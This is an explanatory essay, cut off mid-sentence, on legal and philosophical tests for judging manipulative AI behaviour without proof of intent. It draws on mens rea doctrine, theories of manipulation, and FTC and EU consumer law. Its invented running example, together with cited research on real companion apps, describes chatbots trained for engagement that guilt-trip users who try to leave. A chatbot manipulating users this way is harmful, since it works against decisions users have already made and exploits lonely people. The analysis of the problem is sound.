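# Judging manipulative or harmful AI behaviour without proof of intent

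## What intent does in rules against harm, and why it is hard to find in AI systems

Intent-free standards for AI behaviour are tests for deciding, without proof of intent, whether an AI system has deceived, manipulated or otherwise harmed people. Courts and regulators need such tests because many rules are broken only if someone acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a mental-state requirement that lawyers call mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). A chatbot may have no such mental state, and the people who built it may not have wanted what it does. Courts and regulators could instead consider what the makers designed the system to do, which effects they could have foreseen, what the companies behind it knew, and what aims its behaviour implies.

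Courts had trouble establishing intent long before AI. They have always had to guess at other people's thoughts, and they have long dealt with corporations, which have no single mind to examine. But a substitute for intent has to serve the same purposes that intent serves for ordinary defendants, and those purposes are more varied than they first appear.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The best-known American ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The ranking has four levels, with strict liability below them. A shopkeeper whose milk makes a customer ill could fall under any of these.

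A shopkeeper whose milk makes a customer ill acts with purpose if she wants the customer to fall sick, perhaps because of a grudge, and spikes the bottle. She acts with knowledge if she doesn't want anyone to fall sick but sells a batch she knows is contaminated, to avoid the loss, knowing that whoever drinks it is practically certain to become ill. She is reckless if the fridge failed overnight and she suspects the milk has turned but sells it anyway, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She is negligent if she never noticed that the fridge had failed, though any careful shopkeeper would have checked. For criminal negligence, the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so a small lapse is not enough. Under strict liability, a court can convict her even if she checked everything and the supplier tampered with the milk without her knowledge.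 Massachusetts courts held in the 1860s that a prosecutor did not have to prove that a seller of adulterated milk knew of the adulteration, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Morissette v. United States* (1952).

The milk and the illness are the same in each case, and only the shopkeeper's state of mind changes. The important division is between recklessness and negligence. To prove recklessness or any more serious level of fault, a prosecutor has to show what was actually in her mind. Negligence is an objective standard, which means it tests conduct against what a reasonable person would do or foresee, whatever the actor actually thought. Strict liability doesn't require even that comparison.

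If an offence's definition names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. New Hampshire has enacted the Code's four mental states in a section headed *General Requirements of Culpability*. Murder, felonies and misdemeanours in the state require one of the four, but a person can commit a violation, the least serious class of offence, without any of them.

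### What the requirement is for

The most familiar use of intent is to separate wrongs from accidents. In December 1948 a scrap collector named Morissette took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He had worked in daylight, and he told investigators everything he had done and that he thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence and told the jury, in effect, that taking the casings was enough to convict. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that the link between punishment and some mental element is almost as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to", and he cited Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked.

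Intent also affects the degree of blame. American criminal codes typically treat an intentional killing as murder and a reckless one as manslaughter. When the grade of an offence depends on mental state in this way, the *Model Penal Code* sets it by the mental state that the evidence establishes. Civil law also grades some wrongs by intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives copyright as an example: the owner of a work can win without showing intent to infringe, but statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

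A mental-state requirement also protects lawful conduct that is close to what a rule prohibits. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which envisaged her death. Colorado convicted him under an objective standard, which required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court held that this violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. It was concerned that other people would keep quiet about things they have every right to say because they can't tell where the line is, fear that a court will get it wrong, or dread the legal costs. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Under the ruling, the state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk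 that people would take his words as threats. This is a little weaker than the standard Ayres and Balkin describe, which requires proof that the speaker understood he was putting others in fear. The Court acknowledged that some real threats will go unpunished because nobody can prove what the sender thought.

Legislators have dropped the intent requirement where its purposes seemed less pressing. *Morissette* traces the change to the industrial revolution, when fast traffic, crowded cities and mass-produced food and drugs let one careless business hurt many strangers. In such cases, Jackson wrote, the injury is the same whatever the violator intended, the accused can usually prevent it with reasonable care, and penalties are small. In an 1846 case about adulterated tobacco, an English judge gave a more practical reason, that officers would very rarely succeed if they had to prove knowledge.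 Most of these reasons also apply to companies that run chatbots for millions of people. The point about small penalties may not, because a finding of manipulation can cost a company a lot of money and seriously damage its reputation.

### The goodbye example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A companion chatbot, an app that offers conversation and friendship, has 2 million users. Its developer trained it for longer sessions by giving higher scores to replies after which people kept talking, which made such replies more common. Nobody asked for replies that make users feel guilty, but the model sometimes answered a goodbye with a line like "I'll just sit here by myself, then". People who read it tended to stay, so training reinforced such lines. Sessions now last 20 minutes on average when the chatbot answers a goodbye plainly and 26 minutes when it answers with a guilt-inducing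 line. One user in 5,000, or 400 people, comes to serious harm as a result.

Real apps behave in similar ways. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that popular companion apps gave manipulative replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells. In their experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They hypothesise that companies embed these tactics on purpose, but the audit of replies cannot show whether they do.

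Suppose that a rule forbids manipulating users intentionally. Whose intention would count?

The model wrote the words, so it is the natural place to look for intent, but scholars dispute whether current models have intentions. Ayres and Balkin hold that they do not, at least not in the way that humans do. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a legal study of chatbots, calls the matter "by no means resolved in the literature". Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of intent that a program might satisfy. Courts have been cautious about attributing agency to machines. Krook points to rulings in Germany and the United Kingdom, and to decisions by the European and American patent offices, that refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. Inventorship is a different question from intent, though,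 so these rulings are weak evidence of how a court would treat a manipulative chatbot.

The developer is a legal person and can have purposes. Its purpose here was to lengthen sessions, which many lawful products are also designed to do. If its engineers watched only the average session length and never read the goodbyes, they did not know about the guilt. If they never considered the possibility, they were not reckless either, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

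The deployer, which puts the system to use, may be the developer itself or a customer that licensed the model. A customer may have chosen the chatbot's name, voice and price but known even less about its training than the developer did.

The remaining candidate for intent is the user. When the user is the wrongdoer, Krook compares the system to a hammer, which has no intention of its own when a murderer uses it. The comparison fits reasonably well when someone asks a chatbot for the recipe of an illegal drug. Even then, the output is poor evidence of what the user intended, because the model also determines what the answer contains, and Krook expects that investigators would need evidence from outside the conversation. The comparison does not fit the goodbye example at all, because there the user wanted to leave and was the one harmed.

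A prosecutor who must prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness may therefore have nobody to charge, even though 400 people are seriously harmed. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally that rules that depend on intention might shield the use of AI programs from liability.

### Ascribed intent and objective standards

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that the program is never the responsible party. The people and companies that design, train, host and use it should bear the costs of the risks they create. Ayres and Balkin compare the program to an agent who acts for a principal, as an employee acts for an employer, except that this agent has no intentions. A company might then be liable for what its program does, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to the public when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. They add that replacing a human agent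 with an artificial one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin propose two strategies that lawyers already use elsewhere. One is ascribed intent, in which the law assigns an intention to an actor based on the circumstances, without finding that the actor had it. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a person who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow counts as having desired it. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Replies that make people feel guilty foreseeably keep them from leaving, so a court would treat the chatbot as having meant to keep them, and the company would be responsible much as it would be for an employee's actions.

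The alternative is to apply an objective standard, which ignores intention. Where a rule requires that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and implemented the program took reasonable care. Duties stricter than reasonable care would stay as strict as they are for people, so a company whose program manages clients' money as a fiduciary would owe those clients the highest care. In the goodbye example, the test is whether a careful developer who trains a chatbot to lengthen sessions would have checked what it tells people who are trying to leave.

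Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a named person's crimes, and it lists crimes that never happened. In the United States, a public figure who sues a human author has to prove actual malice, meaning that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for a language model. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story and then write it up. Designers would owe a duty of reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering output, testing for risks and updating the system as new problems appear, and a warning label would not excuse them. Ordinary defamation law still applies to a person who publishes what the model wrote, because that person has intentions.

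The ascription strategy goes further than the precedents behind it. The tort rule applies only to someone who knows that the harm is substantially certain, and a foreseeable consequence can be much less likely than that. In a short summary of the essay for a University of Oxford law blog, Ayres and Balkin narrow the presumption by tying it to the actor's state of knowledge, but what a program knows is about as contested as what it intends. Criminal law also restricts presumptions of intent. Morissette's trial judge declared that felonious intent was "presumed by his own act", and the Supreme Court held that a judge may not take the question away from the jury by presuming the answer. Presuming that a chatbot had an intention violates nobody's rights, but sending an engineer to prison on the basis of that presumption would.

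An objective standard avoids these troubles because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but it also doesn't distinguish degrees of blame. A company that overlooked the guilt-laden goodbyes and a company that ordered them have both failed to take reasonable care, so giving them different penalties requires a further test.

### Whether the free-speech argument carries over

Any proposal to replace subjective tests with objective ones must address *Counterman*, in which the Supreme Court refused to make that change for human speakers. Ayres and Balkin accept the Court's reasoning but deny that it applies to programs. Courts tolerate the harm that subjective tests leave unpunished in order to protect human liberty and keep people from censoring themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs exercise neither individual autonomy nor political liberty, and that a program does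 not worry about legal fees or whether its words are lawful. They conclude that programs have no liberty that could outweigh the harm.

One objection is that readers might lose something if liability made chatbots less forthcoming. First Amendment law protects listeners' right to receive ideas and information, and that right is the main reason for protecting commercial speech, such as advertising. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether it rests on the speaker's rights or the listeners'. For example, listeners' desire to hear a statement does not excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice. Listeners' rights therefore give no reason to apply a subjective test to a program, especially one that has no subjective intentions.

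This deals with a listener who wants the false statement, but less well with one who wants the true statements that might be suppressed along with it. The actual-malice rule exists so that fear of a lawsuit does not suppress accurate reporting, and a company liable for negligent falsehoods could train its model to refuse all questions about politicians. Liability would then chill the company, though not the program, and users would get less information. Ayres and Balkin recognise that the law must not chill useful innovation, and they think negligence is flexible enough to avoid this because a company that takes reasonable precautions is not liable for the errors that slip through. The U.S. Supreme Court also remarked in *Counterman* that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chill than most other speech. This helps their case somewhat, although it is far from obvious that a chatbot's conversation,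 as distinct from its advertising, is commercial speech.

The strength of the objection depends on what the rule forbids. It is serious for answers about public figures but weak for the goodbye example, because the public would lose very little if an over-cautious company made its chatbot's farewells duller than necessary.

### Where an imputed intention could come from

Ayres and Balkin ascribe intention based on foreseeable consequences. Krook lists four sources from which one could impute an intention to an AI system: the designer's intention, the intention of the product or service, the user's intention, and the system's foreseeable effects.

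Krook distinguishes between a designer's direct and indirect intent. The companion app Replika advertises "an actual emotional connection", so friendship is a directly intended outcome. In Jeremy Bentham's example of indirect intent, a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. He aims at the deer, but he can be said to indirectly intend the king's death. By the same logic, Krook suggests, Replika's designers may directly intend to give people an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods.

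A product can also have an incentive built into it. A recommender system that exists to keep people on a platform will favour whatever keeps them there, even if no engineer had a particular trick in mind. Krook's example of foreseeable effects is a social media algorithm whose designer wants only to show people interesting things, but whose users foreseeably become more withdrawn and isolated. Krook accepts that foreseeable effects may not be a kind of intention at all, and may just be foreseeability of harm as defined in negligence law.

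The four sources lead to different conclusions when the chatbot responds to a goodbye with a guilt-inducing message. The developer directly intended longer sessions, and indirectly intended the guilt only if it knew that guilt was a likely by-product. The product's incentive favours whatever keeps people in the conversation. The user intended to go to bed. Foreseeable effect can cover these messages without evidence of what a particular person knew or wanted, provided that a reasonable developer would have foreseen them.

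## Whether manipulation requires an intention to manipulate

A rule against manipulation may require intent even if it never mentions it, because intent may be part of what "manipulate" means. Nobody can lie by accident, and some philosophers think nobody can manipulate by accident either. If they are right, a rule against manipulative chatbots would not cover the guilt-inducing goodbyes, even if their effects were foreseeable.

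Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised 2026), includes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the standard examples. A person who answered a friend's goodbye with "I'll just sit here by myself, then" would therefore be a fairly ordinary manipulator. The dispute is over whether the same words are manipulative when no person chose them.

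### Accounts that require a manipulator's mind

Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. On his account, manipulating people means trying to move them away from the influencer's own ideals for them. So someone who frightens you about a danger he sincerely believes in is not manipulating you, even if the danger doesn't exist.

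Anne Barnhill tests this on a real case in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). In 2018 Donald Trump's political team ran an advertisement that combined pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants with footage of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. If its makers thought that fear of the migrants was appropriate, the advertisement was not manipulative on Noggle's account, although many people would consider it a textbook case.

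In the goodbye example, an assessor would have to find someone who thought that users should not feel guilty and tried to make them feel guilty anyway. The engineers had no opinion about this because they never read the goodbyes. By the same test, a designer who sincerely believed that people owe a lonely chatbot their company could write the same lines on purpose without manipulating anyone. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the ideal are valid. The philosopher Jason Hanna judges the fault objectively, so his account would count the sincere designer as manipulative. But he still requires intentional influence, so his account would not cover lines that nobody designed.

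Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They also describe it as steering people toward the manipulator's ends, which seems to require a manipulator that has ends of its own. Users can see the chatbot's guilt-inducing goodbye, and many would recognise it for what it is, but they can't see that training favoured such lines because people who read them tend to stay. Whether the chatbot manipulates them therefore depends on whether the definition requires the message itself to be hidden or only the reason for it.

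Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the secrecy requirement altogether, and his main counterexample is a guilt trip, taken from Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her holiday. He hides nothing from her. A secrecy test would also be easy for companies to evade. The developer could announce on the app's first screen that its chatbot tries to keep people talking, and the guilt would probably work about as well.

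Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires a mens rea, the legal term for a culpable state of mind. The manipulator must aim to get the other person to do something, and must show too little concern for that person as an agent. Baron thinks recklessness about the method is enough if the manipulator has that aim. Manipulators need not think of their conduct as manipulation, or even be aware of their aim.

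This account comes much closer to counting the developer as manipulative, since the developer aimed to keep people talking and rewarded whatever worked without looking at what the chatbot told them. Unlike criminal recklessness, Baron's "insufficient concern" seems broad enough to include a failure to look. People readily call advertisers manipulative even though advertisers don't know their targets individually, so the developer could be manipulative even if it only wanted longer sessions in general and wasn't targeting the particular user who was trying to go to bed.

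The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser version, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to keep it from interacting with users manipulatively. This is close to a negligence standard. Oddly, if two chatbots wrote exactly the same things, but one developer had tested thoroughly and missed the goodbyes while the other had never tested at all, only the second chatbot would be manipulative.

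### Manipulating without knowing it

Kate Manne weakens the requirement further with the case of Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by sending them extravagant presents. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty and would sincerely deny having one, but Manne still thinks she is manipulating them. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to, like Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries hard to stop manipulating people and can't.

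Manne still requires, tentatively, that Joan have some motive, even an unconscious one, to affect her relatives in this way. Without one, they might feel manipulated, but she would not have manipulated them. The argument therefore doesn't show that something without a mind can manipulate. A critic can also reject the example by saying that Joan is only tactless.

Asking Joan would not reveal her motive, so an observer has to infer it from how well the presents are suited to producing guilt and from her continuing to send them. A company's sincere statement that it never wanted users to feel guilty would be about as inconclusive as Joan's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about young children, who often seem manipulative before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

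### Accounts built to cover machines

In "Manipulative machines", another chapter of the 2022 collection, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to explain manipulation without appealing to motive. They begin with definitions that describe only the influence. In 2014, Barnhill had defined manipulation as directly influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the relevant ideals, in ways that are typically not in their interest. She left open whether intent is also necessary. If it is not, a chatbot can meet the definition.

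Something can cause faulty beliefs, emotions or desires without manipulating anyone. Pepp and colleagues give two examples. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin, straight streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, a groundless fear and a pointless desire to step around it. Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to buy alcohol.

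They add the condition that a behaviour's influence on people counts as manipulation only if the behaviour occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud and the stranger don't meet this condition, since the mud's resemblance to a crack isn't caused by its tendency to frighten Jane, and the stranger's appearance isn't caused by its effect on Daniel. Joan's presents do meet it, since she sends them partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty.

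The condition also covers systems that behave in ways their makers did not expect. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the four philosophers, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to recommend things that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks, and ends up showing videos that urge insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer never intended this, yet the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching who would not, on reflection, have chosen to.

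The goodbye example meets the condition in the same way. Training reinforced the line because people who feel guilty tend to stay. The chatbot therefore writes the line partly because it makes people feel guilty, although nobody chose it for that reason.

A chatbot with identical output could fail the condition. Suppose a developer trains a model only to imitate human conversation, and it picks up guilt-laden farewells from novels and chat logs. It writes them because people write them, regardless of the effect on session length. But people often say such things because they work, so one could trace the explanation back a step further. Pepp and colleagues don't settle how far back an assessor may go, which could matter a great deal for language models because they learn from human writing.

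They consider three ways to understand talk of manipulative machines. It might be literally true under the existing concept of manipulation. It might be loose but useful, as when people call a crime scene suggestive. Or philosophers might improve the concept so that it better serves its purposes. They think the last option is the most promising, partly because a concept that doesn't require intention would spare lawmakers from writing rules that depend on fallible judgements about what people intended.

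Michael Klenk's indifference view starts from what manipulators don't care about. In an earlier paper, *Interpersonal Manipulation* (2021), he objects to theories in which manipulators aim to violate norms of good belief or emotion, because he thinks such violations are usually a side effect. A fraudster who fakes a distressing message wants the money, and would presumably be just as happy to get it with an honest message.

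Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal by means that are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. Good persuasion shows people why they have reason to do something, while a manipulator uses whatever means will achieve the goal. Even sound arguments can therefore be manipulative, for example when a politician uses them only because they win votes and would switch to slogans if slogans worked better.

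The word "aimed" seems to bring intention back, so Klenk replaces intention with function. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and very hard to cancel. This design exists because it serves the function of locking customers in, even if no individual intended that result. Influence that serves such a function is not accidental. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* gives the need to separate purposeful from accidental influence as the main reason scholars have insisted on intention.

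To apply the view, Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one that would have been selected to reveal reasons. When a user says she is going to bed, a chatbot selected for that purpose might remind her that she had wanted to finish a job application tonight, which she can weigh against sleep. The reply "I'll just sit here by myself, then" doesn't point to any such reason, and training would have favoured it whether or not she had a reason to stay.

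However, almost everything else the chatbot does also fails the same test. Training for longer sessions also rewarded its good jokes and interesting facts because they kept people talking. The indifference view has difficulty explaining why the chatbot's use of guilt is worse. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI as manipulative "remains a key challenge".

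In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also approaches the question from the victim's side. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, is a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would still be the result of manipulation. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, an assessor could ignore the chatbot's inner workings but would have to say what injustice the user suffered, and people may disagree about whether six minutes of undeserved guilt is one.

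### Weather, music and advertising

The usual objection to dropping the intention requirement is that far too many things would then count as manipulative. Rain changes people's moods and music makes them cry, and neither does so by giving them reasons. One could accept this result and hold that only the effect on the person matters. Pepp and colleagues reject this response on practical grounds. Chance influences are so numerous and varied that preventing them one by one would achieve little, whereas a system that produces an influence because the influence works will keep producing it.

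Pepp and colleagues' causal condition and Klenk's appeal to functions both exclude the weather, because rain does not fall in order to make anyone gloomy. Music is harder to exclude. Composers write sad film scores because such scores make audiences cry, so a score meets the causal condition. On Pepp and colleagues' account, it is then manipulative if crying falls short of some ideal. Crying at a sad scene in a film seems not to, but crying at a charity appeal is less clear. Klenk's view has more difficulty excluding the score, unless feeling sad can itself be a way of seeing reasons.

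Defenders can reply that manipulation is often harmless. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts many ordinary social courtesies as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. This may be good philosophy, but if the concept includes tact and film music, a regulator's ban on manipulation needs a further condition, such as harm, to be workable.

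Advertising is different because many people already think it manipulates. Allen Wood holds that advertising as an institution manipulates people, without any individual manipulator, by encouraging them to think only of themselves and the near future. Baron would prefer to say that advertisers manipulate. Pepp and colleagues suggest that endlessly repeated jingles may meet their condition, since jingles became common partly because they make people act on passing desires. They admit that this history is oversimplified, but argue that the charge of manipulation would be much less plausible if the effect on people had nothing to do with why jingles exist.

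### Whether the label matters

Barnhill doubts that anyone needs to settle these disputes to judge a particular practice. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign sent undecided voters information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Supposing the messages were entirely true, on one account they were not manipulation, because they worked through the voters' understanding, but on another they might be, because the voters saw only a flattering selection of his policies. Barnhill thinks one can ask whether such selective messages are a problem without first deciding whether to call them manipulation.

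She gives three reasons for setting the label aside. First, philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, and PhilEvents' *Manipulation* (2025), which announces a symposium on three rival theories, confirms that they haven't yet. Second, the questions that matter in practice are whether an influence is problematic and who should do what about it. Third, a tidy definition might lead people to overlook bad influences that fall just outside it. If manipulation must be covert, for example, an openly racist appeal to fear is not manipulation, and an ethicist who looks only for manipulation might miss it.

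Barnhill wants people to ask whether an influence is covert, false or misleading, or has other particular features that bother them. The chatbot's goodbye is overt and contains no clear falsehood, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the program will be lonely. It also works against a decision the user has already made. Reaching these answers requires no theory of machine intention, and an engineer can use them to see what to change.

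In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk replies that general categories save work. There are too many techniques of influence to evaluate one at a time, and knowing that one is manipulative tells people something about how it works and what might be wrong with it. Barnhill seems right about ethics, where one can describe a harm in as many words as it takes, but if a statute prohibits "manipulative" techniques, a judge has to decide what the word covers.

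### What an assessor would have to observe

The accounts send an assessor to different evidence, as the goodbye example shows.

| Account | What the assessor must establish | Evidence in the goodbye example |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | Someone tried to give users feelings or beliefs that he himself considered faulty | Internal messages in which designers call the guilt unwarranted and ask for it anyway |
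| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Users did not notice the influence and could not easily have done so | Interviews that ask users why they stayed |
| Baron | Someone aimed to change what users did and cared too little about how | The training objective, and records of who checked the replies |
| Manne | Someone had a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to influence users this way | A pattern of keeping features that work through guilt |
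| Pepp and colleagues | The replies impair users' judgement and occur partly because they do | The rate of guilt-inducing replies before and after training for longer sessions |
| Klenk | The purpose of showing users their reasons does not explain the choice of replies | A comparison with replies selected to help users decide whether to stay |
| Barnhill (2022) | The reply has specific features that make it objectionable | Transcripts, complaints and session lengths |

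An outside researcher with access only to the app could collect most of the evidence for Barnhill's questions and the secrecy test. The causal condition is harder to check. A transcript shows that the chatbot makes people feel guilty, but to learn whether it does so because guilt keeps them talking, the researcher would need the training records or an earlier version of the model, both of which the developer has.

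## Where consumer law asks for a state of mind

Most consumer law doesn't use the word "manipulative", so regulators can often avoid the dispute over what it means. In the United States and the European Union, they ask whether a practice misled people or treated them unfairly, which they can usually decide without knowing what the company intended. State of mind matters more when a court decides how much the company must pay. Some newer AI statutes, however, prohibit conduct only if it is intentional.

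### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a practice is unlawful if it is either deceptive or unfair.

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or choose regarding a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

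In the goodbye example, the chatbot's line "I'll just sit here by myself, then" implies that the program will be alone and sorry about it. The developer could answer that reasonable adults wouldn't take the line literally. That answer is weaker for a companion app than for a tax calculator, because the developer sells the feeling of company, often to lonely people. Materiality is easier to show, because sessions last six minutes longer when the chatbot uses such a line. The developer could not defend itself by showing that no engineer ever read the goodbyes.

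Congress wrote the unfairness test into section 5 in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Intent is not an element here either. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company ran a website where customers could create and send cheques, and it did little to check that they controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used the site heavily. The company blamed them, but a federal appeals court held the company liable because the harm was a predictable consequence of how it ran the site. The FTC did not have to prove that the company actually knew of the harm.

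The guilt alone would probably not count as substantial injury, because the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness ordinarily excludes emotional harm, but the serious harm to 400 people probably would. The developer's best argument is that users could have avoided the harm by closing the app. But the 1980 statement focuses particularly on sellers who create or exploit obstacles to consumers' free decisions, and a reply that makes leaving feel unkind is arguably such an obstacle. The developer would also struggle to name a benefit, because although users may enjoy long conversations, they would lose very little if the chatbot said goodnight.

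### When penalties depend on knowledge

A company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually receives an order to stop. If it violates the order, it faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (in 2025). The FTC can seek penalties for a first offence if the company broke one of the agency's specific trade rules "with actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The company must have known, or be treated as having known, that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

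The second half of that phrase describes constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a company because it should have found out. In *United States v. National Financial Services* (1996), a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have known of the rule and that the conduct broke it. A court can apply this knowledge requirement without finding what anyone at the company thought. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that does something the agency has already condemned in a contested case against someone else, but then it has to prove actual knowledge.

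The FTC has no rule about how chatbots say goodbye, so the developer would probably face an order rather than a fine. The FTC could then ask a court for refunds for users under another section of the Act, but it would have to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

When setting a civil penalty, a court must consider the company's degree of culpability. It could therefore fine a developer that ordered guilt-inducing farewells more than one that overlooked them, which partly answers the complaint that an objective standard treats every violator alike.

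Every American state also has its own consumer protection statute, and the statutes differ in when the seller's state of mind matters. New York's highest court held in 1995 that a consumer who sues over a deceptive practice need not prove intent to defraud, although a judge may increase the damages for a wilful or knowing violation. In Colorado, by contrast, many of the practices listed in the statute are unlawful only if the seller acted knowingly or recklessly.

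Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the damages available depend on the seller's state of mind. A consumer who proves that a listed deceptive practice caused a loss can recover economic damages, in many cases without showing what the seller knew. If the seller acted knowingly, the consumer can also recover for mental anguish, and the court may award up to three times the economic damages. If the seller acted intentionally, the court may also triple the damages for mental anguish.

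The Texas statute defines "knowingly" as actual awareness of the deception or unfairness, which a court may infer from outward signs. Acting intentionally also requires a specific intent that the consumer rely on the deception to her detriment. But a court may also infer intention from flagrant disregard of prudent and fair business practices, if the disregard is serious enough that the seller should be treated as having acted intentionally. Texas ascribed intent in this way to sellers such as used-car dealers and roofers long before it had an AI statute.

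These grades would matter a lot to someone who had paid for the companion app. She might have lost a few months' subscription fees, and most of the harm might be distress. She could probably recover only the fees, at most, if the engineers never read the farewells, but she could also claim for the distress if they read them and left them in.

### The average consumer in EU law

The main European rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies to nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader ("professional diligence") and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to decide, so that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise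 have taken. The directive also has specific provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and a list of practices that are always unfair.

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges have to work out how such a person would typically react, without needing a survey. Critics have called this consumer more rational than real shoppers, and in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, judges use the average member of that group. The developer of a companion app could reasonably be expected to foresee that lonely people will use it, though loneliness is not on the directive's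 list of vulnerabilities.

A transactional decision is mainly a decision about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive reads the term broadly, to include a decision to go on using a service, for example by scrolling further through a feed. On that reading, the user who says goodnight to a chatbot but stays for six more minutes has taken a transactional decision. Under the guidance, a dark pattern, an interface that subverts or impairs a user's choice, can break the directive even if no one intended to deploy it. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it matches the leading case on intent.

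That case, *UPC Magyarország* (2015), concerned a clerical error. A Hungarian cable customer named Szabó wanted to end his subscription on the last day he had paid for. The company told him that his last bill covered him until 10 February 2011, when it really covered him until 10 January. He cancelled for the later date, and the company billed him about €18 for the extra month. The Hungarian authorities fined the company about €85, and it objected that it had made an isolated mistake affecting one customer.

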